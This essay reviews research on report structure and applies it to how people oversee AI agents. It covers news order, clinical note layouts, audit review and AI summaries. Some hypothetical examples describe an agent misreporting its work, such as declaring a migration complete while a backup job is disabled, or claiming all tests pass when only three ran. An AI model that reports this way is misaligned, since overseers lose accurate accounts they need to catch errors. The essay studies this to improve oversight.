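While reading, participants also had to react to a signal. Researchers use the reaction time to estimate how much attention the reading leaves free. Reactions were slower during the chronological stories, which Sternadori suggests require more work to construct the meaning. A slow reaction could also mean that the reader is absorbed in the story, although participants didn't report enjoying either form more. Memory didn't differ between the two forms, whether participants answered questions with cues or had to recognise details.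 Comprehension was slightly better for the inverted pyramid, but the difference was only marginally significant.

If this result carried over to agent reports, putting the conclusion first might free a little of an overseer's attention, but it wouldn't help them remember more. The extra attention could be useful to someone following several agents at once.

Other experiments found an advantage in telling events in order. In a Dutch experiment, 190 adults read four short local news articles, either all as inverted pyramids or all as chronological narratives, and then judged 33 statements about them true or false. Readers of the narratives got 72% right, compared with 54% for readers of the inverted pyramids. There are reasons to be cautious about this large gap. Guessing would score about 50%, so readers of the inverted pyramids seem to have learned almost nothing, which is odd for articles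 of 187 to 272 words. The narratives were also longer, and they quoted or paraphrased people whose views the inverted pyramids only described.

The same readers liked the inverted pyramids slightly more, rating them 6.85 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.44 for the narratives. If overseers are similar, asking which style of report they prefer won't show which one informs them better.

The effect may depend on what readers already know. Emde, Klimmt and Schluetz (2016) compared narrative with the inverted pyramid among adolescents and found that narrative helped only those who knew little about the subject. This may be because an inverted pyramid gives the outcome before the events that led to it, so readers have to supply the background from memory. An overseer who knows the company's database could do this easily, but a newcomer might understand the migration better if the report described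 events in order.

However, Kulkarni and colleagues cite an experiment by DeAngelo and Yegiyan (2019) in which people recalled inverted-pyramid stories more accurately than narrative ones, even though they spent less time on the pages.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested a BBC article about HS2, a British high-speed railway project, against four new versions of the story with 1,268 people. Each participant saw one version and rated how well informed they felt, out of 10, before and after. The most successful version, which told the story as a series of questions that readers could open and close, raised the average rating by 2.96 points. The original article, an inverted pyramid, raised it by 2.38.

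The researchers see their results as support for linear storytelling. However, the plain-text narrative version, which they designed as a direct test of structure, raised the rating by only 2.23 points, slightly less than the original did. It did better on other questions, such as whether people felt able to judge if the railway was a good idea. All of these questions measure how informed people felt, not how much they had learned.

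General research on stories doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 78 samples totaling 33,078 people and found that people understood and remembered stories better than essays. But stories also tend to have characters, conflicts, emotions and familiar subjects. A chronological list of commands has the time order of a story but few of these other features, so it may not share the advantage.

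Participants in most of these experiments had a set of texts to read and knew they would be asked questions, so they probably read further than they would have at home. Under those conditions, neither order has a consistent advantage. Putting the conclusion first, as in the inverted pyramid, could still help people who stop reading early, but the experiments cast doubt on the stronger claim that it helps everyone understand the rest.

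### Few tests of summaries and bottom lines

Controlled tests of executive summaries and the "bottom line up front" rule are scarce. Suchan (1989), in *Investigative Report Writing*, studied the background-check reports that US officials use to decide on security clearances. Like people overseeing AI agents, these officials have to judge a case from someone else's written account. Suchan called for more research into how the design and organisation of such reports could help officials absorb them quickly.

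Unlike the news experiments, *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making* (Suchan, 1998) measured the quality of readers' decisions. Staff at a medium-sized US federal agency evaluated reports written either in the agency's usual bureaucratic style or in a "high-impact" style, which is plain and direct and usually puts the main point first. Those who read the high-impact reports did not make significantly better decisions.

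Judging by the staff's comments, the result may have occurred because the high-impact reports didn't look like reports to them, which distracted them from the content. People might get used to a new style in time, so a test of their first encounter with it may underestimate its benefits. The two styles also differ in wording, so the result can't show the effect of order alone.

Length is a further problem in tests of executive summaries, because a summary is much shorter than the report it introduces. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School emailed a request to 7,002 school district leaders in a randomised experiment, and they cite the result as evidence that people are more likely to read and respond to shorter messages.

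### Rearranging a doctor's note

Clinical notes provide a closer parallel to agents' reports. A doctor writes a note after seeing a patient, and colleagues later read it, often in a hurry, to decide what to do. In the 1960s the physician Lawrence Weed introduced a standard order for these notes, known as SOAP:

- Subjective: what the patient says about the problem.
- Objective: what the examination and tests found.
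- Assessment: what the doctor thinks is wrong.
- Plan: what the doctor intends to do about it.

An APSO note puts the assessment and plan before the subjective and objective sections. The assessment is the doctor's conclusion, and those two sections contain the evidence for it. Switching from SOAP to APSO is therefore similar to moving an agent's conclusion from the end of its report to the beginning.

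Supporters of APSO argue that readers go straight to the conclusion anyway. *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype* (Belden, Koopman and colleagues, 2017) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten hospital doctors read the assessment and plan more closely than any other section. When the doctors then briefed someone verbally on the patient, more than 90% of the information came from those two parts. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019), however, 22 doctors in specialist training described how they read a single note. Fourteen mentioned starting with the subjective section, and only six with the assessment and plan.

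Belden and colleagues asked 16 primary care physicians to look up information in four layouts, a traditional SOAP note and three APSO notes. One APSO note had two columns, one had collapsible sections, and one had both. Each layout held a different patient's note of similar complexity, and the researchers varied the order of the layouts between physicians. The tasks had limits of 15 to 30 seconds, and the researchers interrupted one task with a typical question from a colleague.

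Placing the assessment and plan at the top did not make them significantly faster to find. Physicians who have read thousands of SOAP notes presumably know to scroll down for the conclusion, so moving it saves them little time. The larger differences were in two other sections, the list of the patient's symptoms and the physical examination:

| Layout | Median time, symptoms | Median time, examination | Odds of finding an item, relative to SOAP |
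|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 20.0 s | 23.0 s | 1 |
| APSO, two columns | 18.7 s | 22.0 s | 1.66 |
| APSO, collapsible | 13.4 s | 12.2 s | 1.73 |
| APSO, two columns and collapsible | 12.9 s | 12.6 s | 1.37 (not significant) |

Readers were much faster with the collapsible layouts, but order doesn't explain this. The section headings in those layouts listed the abnormal findings, and open sections showed the abnormal terms in bold and colour. The two-column APSO note had neither feature, and its times were almost the same as those for SOAP.

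Accuracy is harder to interpret. If physicians found 70% of the items in a SOAP note, an odds ratio of 1.66 would mean they found about 79% in the two-column APSO note. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.63, so the true effect could be tiny. The two-column note also differed from SOAP in its columns as well as its order, and no layout changed only the order, so some or all of the improvement could be due to having more of the note on the screen at once.

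Doctors may also overestimate how much APSO speeds them up. Belden and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Lin and colleagues at a hospital system that had switched to APSO. Its physicians preferred the new order and said it was quicker to use, but the researchers measured no difference in speed.

### The value of a consistent order

The 2019 study comes closer to testing order alone. Each of 23 doctors in training read four patient cases, with nine notes per case, and summarised each case aloud. One case had all its notes in SOAP order, another in APSO order and a third in SAPO order (subjective, assessment, objective, plan). The fourth case had three notes in each order. The researchers varied which case got which arrangement.

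The doctors read the APSO cases fastest, about 1.0 minute faster than the SOAP cases and 1.9 minutes faster than the mixed ones. They spent an average of 4.23 minutes per case scrolling, or around 39% of their reading time, which implies a total of about 11 minutes per case. APSO notes therefore took roughly a tenth less time to read than SOAP notes. SOAP had the lowest workload score on a standard questionnaire, but the scores were close, and the researchers suggest that APSO might feel easier once readers are used to it. These differences are tentative because the study had so few participants and no tests of statistical significance.

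The unpredictable order of the mixed cases seems to have slowed readers down. If only the position of each section mattered, an equal mix of the three orders should take their average time. SAPO took 0 to 1.0 minutes longer than APSO, so that average would be 0.3 to 0.7 minutes longer than APSO. The mixed cases took 1.9 minutes longer than APSO. Unpredictability therefore seems to have added 1.2 to 1.6 minutes, which is more than the difference between SOAP and APSO.

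A familiar order lets readers go directly to what they need, even when it is at the bottom. This would also explain why Belden's physicians found the assessment no faster when it was at the top. It fits Suchan's finding too, since staff who were used to bureaucratic reports had trouble seeing past an unfamiliar style. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an advice article for neurologists, recommends that each organisation choose either SOAP or APSO and use it throughout.

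Overseers might benefit in the same way. If an agent's reports always had a section for caveats in the same place, the overseer would know where to look and would notice if the section was missing or empty. If one report put failures at the top and the next put them mid-paragraph, the overseer would have to search each time or risk missing them. But a fixed order makes it easy to skip a section deliberately, and no study of clinical notes has measured whether readers come to do that.

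The 2019 study suggests that each doctor could write in their preferred template while the software displays the sections to colleagues in a standard order. This should be even easier for agents, because an interface could require a verdict, caveats and an action summary as separate fields and display them in the same order for every agent.

### Looking up an answer and checking it

In all of these clinical studies, the researchers assumed that the notes were right. Belden's physicians looked up which drugs a colleague had prescribed but did not assess whether the prescriptions made sense. The 2019 study measured how long participants took to read and summarise a case but did not report how accurate the summaries were. An overseer who wants to know whether the migration finished is doing a similar lookup. But to decide whether to accept the work, they have to compare the agent's verdict with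 the evidence.

One layout in Belden and colleagues' experiment accidentally included something closer to this task. In the two-column collapsible note, the heading of the physical examination mistakenly disagreed with the text beneath it, which was hidden until the reader opened the section. The physicians did disproportionately badly with this note, and the researchers saw that participants trusted the display less after discovering the discrepancy. They reasonably removed the examination section from their accuracy comparison for all four layouts. But an overseer most needs to look further when a summary is wrong and the details are hidden, and the experiment was not designed to measure how many people did.

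Jennifer Middleton, a family physician who supervises doctors in training, objected to APSO for a related reason in a 2018 article on the medical website KevinMD. Middleton's hospital system had encouraged everyone to switch, arguing that nobody reads the subjective and objective sections. But supervisors have to read those sections, and after several months Middleton still found it jarring to see the conclusion first. Middleton also worried that the new order would discourage people from reading the patient's story.

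This is one doctor's opinion, and someone used to SOAP might dislike any change. But the objection reflects a real difference between readers. A colleague who trusts the diagnosis mainly needs to know what it is, while a supervisor has to judge whether the findings support it. If the findings come first, the supervisor can form their own view before seeing the trainee's. Seeing the diagnosis first may anchor the supervisor's judgment.

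Findings can also show whether someone did the work properly. Middleton points out that a note made up entirely of ticked boxes and template text can leave a reader wondering whether the doctor asked every question and examined everything. The assessment in such a note could still look sensible. Similarly, an agent might claim that "all tests pass" when the test output shows that only three ran.

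A direct test would be to give supervisors notes in both orders, including some with an assessment that the findings contradict, and count how many of the wrong assessments they catch. This would also help explain why doctors saved a minute by reading APSO notes. They may have found the same information faster, or they may have read less of the findings after seeing the conclusion. The difference matters little to someone looking up a prescription, but a supervisor who saves time by skipping the findings has not checked the assessment.

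## Does seeing a verdict first weaken a reviewer's own judgement?

A supervisor who reads a trainee's diagnosis before the findings could end up checking only whether the findings fit it, which is easier than working out what is wrong with the patient. Financial auditors review each other's work under a similar arrangement, which accounting researchers have studied in experiments for over thirty years. More recently, researchers have run experiments on a similar question about AI-written summaries.

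### How auditors treat a junior's conclusion

Junior auditors do most of the detailed checking of a company's accounts and record their evidence and conclusions in working papers, which a more senior auditor reviews and signs off. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, treats this review as a defence against accepting an innocent explanation for an odd figure when the real cause is an error or fraud. The reviewer's position is similar to that of an AI agent's overseer, since both must use a record written by whoever did the work to judge whether its conclusion is sound.

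Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, had auditors review a junior's memo about a debt that a major customer owed the client. The junior concluded in some versions that the client could collect the debt and in others that it couldn't. The memo was either neutral or slanted. A slanted memo emphasised the evidence that fitted the junior's conclusion and played down the evidence that didn't. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

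This makes sense if reviewers treat the conclusion as evidence. Suppose a fair-minded junior writes "collectible" for 90% of good debts and 20% of bad ones. A reviewer who starts out undecided should be 82% confident that a debt is good if this junior calls it collectible. A junior who is arguing for a clean result might write "collectible" for 95% of good debts and 60% of bad ones, in which case the reviewer should be only 61% confident. A visible slant suggests that the junior is of the second kind.

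Reviewers who rely less on a conclusion don't necessarily judge it better, though. A slanted memo can reach the right answer, and discounting it is then a mistake. Tan and Trotman (2003) found in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* that the number of errors reviewers detect in slanted papers depends on the particular combination of junior and reviewer.

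Readers also have to notice the slant to discount it, which may be harder when the writer is an agent. If all of an agent's reports have the same confident tone, the overseer has no neutral report to compare them with. A report that opens with "The database migration is complete" and ends by mentioning that the backup job was disabled doesn't look slanted, because writers are normally advised to put the conclusion first.

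Ballou cites a 1993 experiment by Libby and Trotman in which audit reviewers remembered more of the evidence against a junior's conclusion than of the evidence for it. Junior auditors doing the original work, by contrast, mostly look for evidence that confirms their explanation, according to the research Ballou reviews. Seeing the conclusion first may therefore help someone whose job is to find fault, because it gives them a specific claim to challenge.

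### The evidence can carry the verdict

Moving the conclusion to the end might not remove its influence, because whoever reached it also chose and arranged the evidence. In a 1992 experiment published in *The Accounting Review*, Ricchiute found that the order of working papers affected audit partners' "going-concern" decisions, which are judgements about whether a client is likely to stay in business. The experiment tested the effect of order itself on experienced people making the kind of decision they make at work.

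Ricchiute's *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) examined where the order of evidence comes from. Senior auditors made an initial decision about a client and then documented the evidence for a partner. Their decisions biased which evidence they later recognised, and the order they put it in affected the partners' decisions. A senior's verdict could therefore have some influence on a partner who hadn't read it. An agent usually writes its final report after finishing the task, so the outcome could affect which steps the report describes and in what order, even if the verdict comes last.

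Experience seems to reduce order effects. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) describes an experiment in which more experienced auditors showed less of the recency effect (giving more weight to later information) that the belief-adjustment model predicts for mixed news. Many people who oversee agents have no comparable experience of reviewing other people's work.

The amount of evidence matters as well as its order. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, gave auditors a detailed case modelled on a real client that had experienced fraud. The auditors assessed the client's control environment, meaning the general conditions in a company that help to prevent errors and fraud, and justified their assessment in one of three kinds of memo:

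- A supporting memo gives the evidence for the writer's conclusion.
- A balanced memo gives the important evidence on both sides.
- A component memo gives the important evidence on both sides for each part of the task separately.

The auditors who wrote a component memo were the most confident that the company's controls would prevent fraud, although this type of memo sounds the most careful. Agoglia and colleagues explain that even a company with fraud usually has more good features than bad ones. Going through the company part by part brings up many more of the good ones, so each weakness counts for less. The type of memo also affected the judgements of the people who reviewed it.

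A long action summary could have the same effect on an overseer. Suppose the overseer forms an impression by averaging, and counts the verdict "complete" as +2, the disabled backup job as −4 and each routine step as 0. The verdict and the disabled job alone average −1. Adding eight routine steps brings the average to −0.2, so the report seems almost neutral, though the overseer has learned nothing reassuring about the backups.

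Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure*, paired each writer with a reviewer and had both judge how likely ten specific risk factors were to be a problem. Writers of component memos again took too favourable a view. Reviewers with more experience of fraud assessments corrected for this more than the others. The paper's explanation is that less experienced reviewers anchor on the writer's assessment. Neither of these two experiments varied whether the conclusion came at the start or end of a memo, so they can't show whether reviewers would anchor less on a conclusion placed at the end.

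### AI summaries before and after customer reviews

Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of a product's customer reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a summary is more influential when people see it before the reviews. In the study, 278 US residents imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the seller's description first. In half of the design, they then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and in the other half the reviews came first. After each of the three stages, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

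The researchers took real summaries and reversed the judgements by hand, so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features. The four reviews were either all positive or all negative, so they agreed with the summary for some products and conflicted with it for others.

To compare good and bad news, Wang and colleagues measured how far each source moved people in its own direction:

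$$\text{influence} = (\text{rating after} - \text{rating before}) \times v$$

Here $v$ is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. If a negative summary lowers someone's rating from 4 to 2, its influence is +2.

In a model that covered both sources, average influence was 0.250 points higher for attitude and 0.221 points higher for purchase intent when the AI summary came first. These positive coefficients mean that the order affected the two sources differently. If both sources had gained equally from coming first, the summary's gain would have cancelled out the reviews' loss, and the coefficients would be close to zero. Wang and colleagues, however, interpret the coefficients as support for their hypothesis that people anchor on whichever source they see first.

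In a model of the AI summaries alone, the order coefficients are 0.503 for attitude and 0.442 for purchase intent, twice those for summaries and reviews combined. We would expect this if position mattered for the summaries but not for the reviews. An exploratory comparison of the two sources shows the same pattern.

The effect also depended heavily on whether the summary was good or bad news. For someone with an average prior rating, the fitted coefficients imply these influences on attitude, in points on the five-point scale:

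| AI summary | Shown after the reviews | Shown before the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.62 | 1.48 |
| Positive | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Putting a negative summary first increased its influence by almost 0.9 points, while putting a positive one first increased its influence by only about 0.14. People who had just read a seller's description may have had little room to become more positive. An overseer who expects an agent to succeed could be in a similar position, and most verdicts from agents are positive. The large effect in this experiment is therefore a better guide to reports that open with a failure than to those that open with "complete".

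These figures measure how much people's attitudes changed immediately after reading each source, not their final attitudes. The customer reviews changed attitudes about as much when people read them after an AI summary as when they read them before one. So reading the summary first didn't make people less responsive to the reviews, at least in an experiment that gave them the reviews to read. When the two sources conflicted, reviews changed people's attitudes in about 78% of cases, and summaries in about 54%.

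Readers also have good reason to give a summary less weight when it comes after the reviews, because they have less to learn from it. Similarly, an overseer who has read the log would have little reason to change their mind on reaching the agent's verdict.

The greater danger is that people stop after the summary. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results. Some of those users may have found what they wanted in the summary. But a wrong opening verdict does the most harm to people who never reach the evidence, and the experiment included no such people because every participant saw both sources.

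Participants were not very good at identifying which source had influenced them more. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. Ranking a source as less helpful isn't quite the same as denying its influence, but the result resembles that of the code-review experiment, in which most programmers thought a file's position had made no difference to them.

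### The same summary higher or lower on a page

A final report puts everything on one page, and the reader can look at its parts in any order. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a summary's position under conditions more like these. They showed 2,004 people mock search results about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one, at the top or in the middle, that emphasised either benefits or harms.

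Having a summary mattered much more than where it appeared. The presence of a summary accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's attitudes to the issue, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis, while its position accounted for 0.4%. Moving the summary from the middle to the top shifted attitudes in its direction by 0.17 standard deviations when it emphasised harms and 0.10 when it emphasised benefits. Only the shift for harms was statistically significant by itself, but the two shifts did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that position matters more for warnings than for reassurance.

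The presence of a summary affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but its position had no significant effect on either. The shift in thresholds that Benk and Miller found also came from the presence of a verdict, not its position. Perhaps reading a verdict at any point produces most of its effect, and its exact position on a short page matters less.

A difference in design helps reconcile the two experiments on AI summaries. Wang and colleagues controlled what people saw at each stage and asked for a new rating every time. Xu and colleagues let people look around a search page, where they can notice a summary early even if it is in the middle. A five-sentence final report is more like the search page. An interface that shows the verdict and hides the details behind a button is more like the staged experiment, except that readers can skip the second stage.

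### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tested this in 2021 with online participants who assessed how likely a defendant was to be arrested again. Everyone saw the defendant's demographics, current charge and criminal history. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the question, while the other answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. They found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of false positives and false negatives.

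Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found a difference that overall accuracy had hidden. They separate two ways of losing points. A person can follow the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss. A person can also follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Both losses are shares of the most that anyone could gain by combining the person's answers with the AI's:

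$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

$R_\varnothing$ is the score from always using either the AI alone or the person alone, whichever scores better overall. $R$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks between them case by case. $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person did. $B$ is the real person's score.

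Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases in which a reviewer's own answer differs from the AI's. The AI is right in 70 of them and the reviewer in 30. Always following the AI would get 70 right, and for simplicity an ideal decision-maker gets all 100. Two invented reviewers each get 74 right:

| | Sees the AI's answer first | Answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Accepts its right answers | 67 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
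| Accepts its wrong answers | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Best possible score at that rate | 80 | 100 |
| Reliance loss | 0.67 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.20 | 0.87 |

In the reanalysis, people who answered before seeing the AI's verdict lost less from following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) but slightly more from misjudging when to follow it (discrimination loss). Their overall performance was closer to the best achievable. Guo and colleagues conclude that answering first can bring people's reliance on an AI closer to the right level without necessarily helping them tell when it is right. In a more extreme case, a reviewer who answers first could follow the AI exactly as often as they should but be no more accurate, because they would overrule it in many of the wrong cases.

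Discrimination loss can rise even if people are no worse at spotting bad advice. The two invented reviewers have almost the same sensitivity in signal detection terms, with a $d'$ of about 1.0 for the one who sees the answer first and 1.1 for the other, but they differ in how readily they refuse. As reliance gets closer to the ideal rate, the best possible score rises, so a person whose actual score stays the same falls further below it.

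A greater readiness to reject answers can still be useful. The reviewer who answers first rejects 17 of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 7 for the other reviewer, but also rejects 13 correct answers, compared with 3. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an overseer when wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong refusals.

Other experiments leave little room for this remedy to help. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on.

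A reviewer who answers before seeing the agent's verdict may become anchored to their own answer. In Ricchiute's 1998 study, senior auditors made their decision before they documented the evidence, and the decision biased their memory of the evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who has already decided that a migration failed might read the agent's report for confirmation, as might one who first read that the migration was complete.

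The most obvious drawback of judging first is the time it takes. Participants in the re-arrest experiment could form a view from a short profile, but an overseer would have to open the log or inspect the new database before reading the report that was meant to make this unnecessary. Suppose a report takes one minute to read and an independent view takes ten minutes to form. With 20 reports a day, reading the reports alone takes 20 minutes, and judging every case first brings the total to 3 hours and 40 minutes. Judging first on only five reports, chosen at random, would bring the total to 70 minutes. This would protect the overseer's judgement only in those five cases, but it might show the overseer how often the agent's verdicts are wrong.

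Extra work can also take up attention that reviewers need for checking. Ballou asked some audit reviewers with experience of financial services to write review notes, which is a normal part of the job. Writing the notes made them more likely to accept a wrong explanation, although it might be expected to make them think harder. A decision aid that helped reviewers recall relevant knowledge made this error less likely, and when reviewers had both the aid and the notes to write, the two effects cancelled out. Ballou suggests that the notes strained the reviewers' limited attention and the aid relieved the strain.

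A quicker version of judging first might therefore be for the overseer to list, before opening the report, what has to be true if the migration succeeded. The tables must match, the application must read from the new server, and the backups must still run. This takes a minute or two and doesn't commit the overseer to a verdict. It would also give them a reason to notice that the report's fifth sentence contradicts the third item on the list.

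### From shoppers and auditors to overseers

The experiments on AI summaries show that a verdict can change people's opinions, but not whether it weakens their judgement. When a negative summary lowers someone's rating of a dog leash by 1.5 points, there is no correct rating to compare it with, and their judgement may even have improved if the leash is bad. An overseer's decision to approve an action can be wrong, so we can't use the size of these shifts to estimate how many more bad actions people would approve if they saw a verdict first.

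Auditors are a closer match in this respect, since some of the cases have a known answer, such as the company that had experienced fraud. But auditors have training and a professional duty to doubt what they read, and they may have to defend their decisions in court. An ordinary user of an agent has none of this and may want the work finished. Such a user would probably rely on the verdict more than an auditor does.

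Training and accountability have limits too. Bloomberg BNA reported in 2015 on an experiment with 119 managers and senior managers at two of the Big Four accounting firms, who had nine years of experience on average. They reviewed a junior's judgement about whether a client should write down the value of its inventory. Their recommendations could differ widely depending on whether the junior had found the client's financial controller pleasant or arrogant, even though all other background information was the same. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) similarly note in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* that evidence from well-known frauds shows auditors sometimes rely too much on weak evidence when it supports a clean result. If a junior's feelings about a client's controller can sway experienced managers, an agent's cheerful tone could plausibly sway a tired programmer.

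An auditor also knows roughly how juniors go wrong because they were once a junior themselves. Agents make different mistakes, and their account of the work can sound just as competent when the work is bad. A plausible description of the process can by itself persuade a reviewer, wherever the verdict appears.

### When an opening verdict should help

An opening verdict saves time on every report and does damage only when it is wrong and the reader fails to catch it. Suppose that putting the verdict first saves $s$ minutes per report, that a share $e$ of verdicts are wrong, and that the opening verdict lowers the overseer's chance of catching a wrong one by $\delta$. If each missed error costs $L$ minutes to put right, and we leave aside good work that the overseer refuses, the verdict-first report is better on average when

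$$s > e\,\delta\,L$$

With $s = 2$, $e = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the break-even point is 200 minutes, so the verdict should come first if a missed error takes less time than that to fix, and the evidence should come first if it takes longer. If only 1% of verdicts are wrong, the break-even point rises to 1,000 minutes.

A verdict that is easy to check keeps $\delta$ small. "212 of 214 tests pass" is harmless to open with if the overseer can rerun the tests with one click, because they know exactly what to verify. "The database migration is complete" is more dangerous because it covers things that no test checks, such as whether the backup job still runs. A disabled backup job causes no trouble until somebody needs the backup. $L$ could then be weeks of lost work, and even a small loss of vigilance from reading the verdict first would outweigh the minutes saved.

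## Where does a caveat have to stand to be noticed and used?

A caveat helps an overseer only if they reach it, notice it, understand what it limits and take it into account. The chance that all this happens is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{used}) = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{changes the decision})$$

Each probability after the first applies only to readers who completed the step before. Suppose half of overseers reach the sentence about the disabled backup job, 80% of those notice it, 80% of those understand it, and half of those act on it. Then 16% of overseers use the caveat. Moving it to the top, so that everyone reaches it, doubles that, but only to 32%. Position mostly affects whether overseers reach and notice a caveat. Understanding depends more on wording, and whether to act should depend on how serious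 the problem is, since it is often right to approve despite a trivial caveat.

In the migration report, the caveat could stand in four positions:

- Before the verdict: "One backup job is off. The database migration is complete."
- Inside the verdict sentence: "The database migration is complete, but one backup job is off."
- Beside the claim it limits: "The new server makes nightly backups, except for one job, which is off", in a paragraph further down.
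- At the end: "One backup job is off", after everything else.

The available experiments compare two or three positions at a time, mostly in advertising and news.

### Reaching and noticing a warning

US regulators require drug advertising to balance benefits and risks, so researchers have studied where drug websites should put their warnings. *Placement and Format of Risk Information* (2017) randomly assigned 5,246 people with high cholesterol or seasonal allergies to versions of a website for a fictitious prescription drug. The risks were at the bottom of the homepage, at the bottom with a notice higher up pointing to them, or on a separate page behind a link. People remembered fewer risks when they had to follow the link. Neither the notice nor the format (paragraph, checklist, bulleted list or highlighted box) made much difference.

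An interface that hides an agent's caveats behind a "details" button resembles the separate page. The experiment can't show whether the top of a page is better than the bottom, because no version put the risks at the top. In interviews for *Consumer Engagement With Risk Information on Prescription Drug Social Media Pages*, people commonly said that risks were easy to find when they appeared near the top of a page or in several places. One participant said that pinned items are usually the most important. Position may therefore affect how important a caveat seems, as well as whether people see it.

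But readers can overlook the top of a page. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2015) describes two experiments on labels that identify an apparent news article as an advertisement. People recognised the advertisement more often with the label in the middle or at the bottom than at the top, and differences in visual attention helped explain why. According to Netimperative, a marketing news site, eye tracking showed that 40% of readers noticed the label at the top, 90% in the middle and 60% at the bottom.

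The label in the middle had an outlined box, which probably explains some of its lead. The label at the top may have done badly because readers are used to skipping whatever is above a headline. If so, an overseer might ignore a warning banner above an agent's report but still read a caveat written as the report's first sentence.

Noticing a label doesn't guarantee understanding it. In an eye-tracking experiment with 120 people, Binford and colleagues found that Facebook users looked at the disclosure on political advertisements, but its wording didn't help them understand who had paid. For the news labels, Netimperative reports that readers were seven times more likely to identify paid content when it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". An overseer who didn't know that job 14 makes the backups would learn little from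 "job 14 set to inactive", wherever it appeared in the report.

Giving one caveat the most prominent position may also draw attention away from the others. Sullivan and colleagues (2018) studied drug websites with promotional videos and concluded that including risks in a video may help people remember those risks but make them remember less about risks that appear only in the text. If an agent's report has three caveats, putting one in the opening sentence could make the other two easier to miss.

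### Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimers in different positions. Its 52 participants read short paragraphs of general advice about finance, medicine or AI, and gave 378 responses in total. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in ordinary type, at the end in bold, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

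| Disclaimer | Mean reported influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| End, ordinary type | 3.23 |
| End, bold | 3.40 |
| Top banner | 3.26 |

Position had no statistically significant effect. However, participants reported an influence of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, and the most influential disclaimer scored only 0.28 points higher. The ratings must therefore largely reflect something other than the disclaimers. Participants may have been thinking of disclaimers on other paragraphs, or choosing a middling answer because the question made no sense without a disclaimer.

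The sample was also small. With about 95 responses per condition and a standard deviation of about 1.25, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 0.36 points between two positions, which is twice the largest difference among the three disclaimers. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence that position doesn't matter.

People also misjudge how much they have read. *A mixed-methods approach to assessing actual risk readership on branded drug websites* (2016) describes an eye-tracking study of 29 people. About 80% said they had read at least half of the information on a drug website, but Fierce Pharma's *Those risk disclosures on drug websites?* reports that they had read much less and generally ignored the risks. A better test would measure what people remember or decide.

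### When the caveat comes last

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) always put the caveat at the end, so their experiments can't compare positions. They do show how a final caveat can affect people who reach it.

Participants read nine short science stories, clicking through one screen at a time. One story reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. It either had no caveat, ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, or added a specific reason to that caveat, such as the simplicity of the empathy task. In one experiment, 83 people rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered the rating by 13.6 points and the specific one by 18.9. Other participants found the stories just as interesting and easy to understand with caveats as without.

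These large effects seem to conflict with research on retractions. In a typical experiment, people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire, and later read that the closet was empty. When asked about the cause, they often still mention the cylinders. Bott and colleagues suggest that their caveats may have worked better than retractions because the caveats limited an inference readers might have drawn, rather than contradicting an earlier statement.

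If this is right, late caveats in agents' reports are riskier when they contradict an earlier claim than when they only limit what an overseer might infer from it. For example, "one backup job is off" limits what an overseer might infer from "the migration is complete", but "two tables failed to copy" contradicts "I copied the tables", and some readers might go on believing the original claim. The agent should correct that claim where it appears, since it can still edit the report before sending it.

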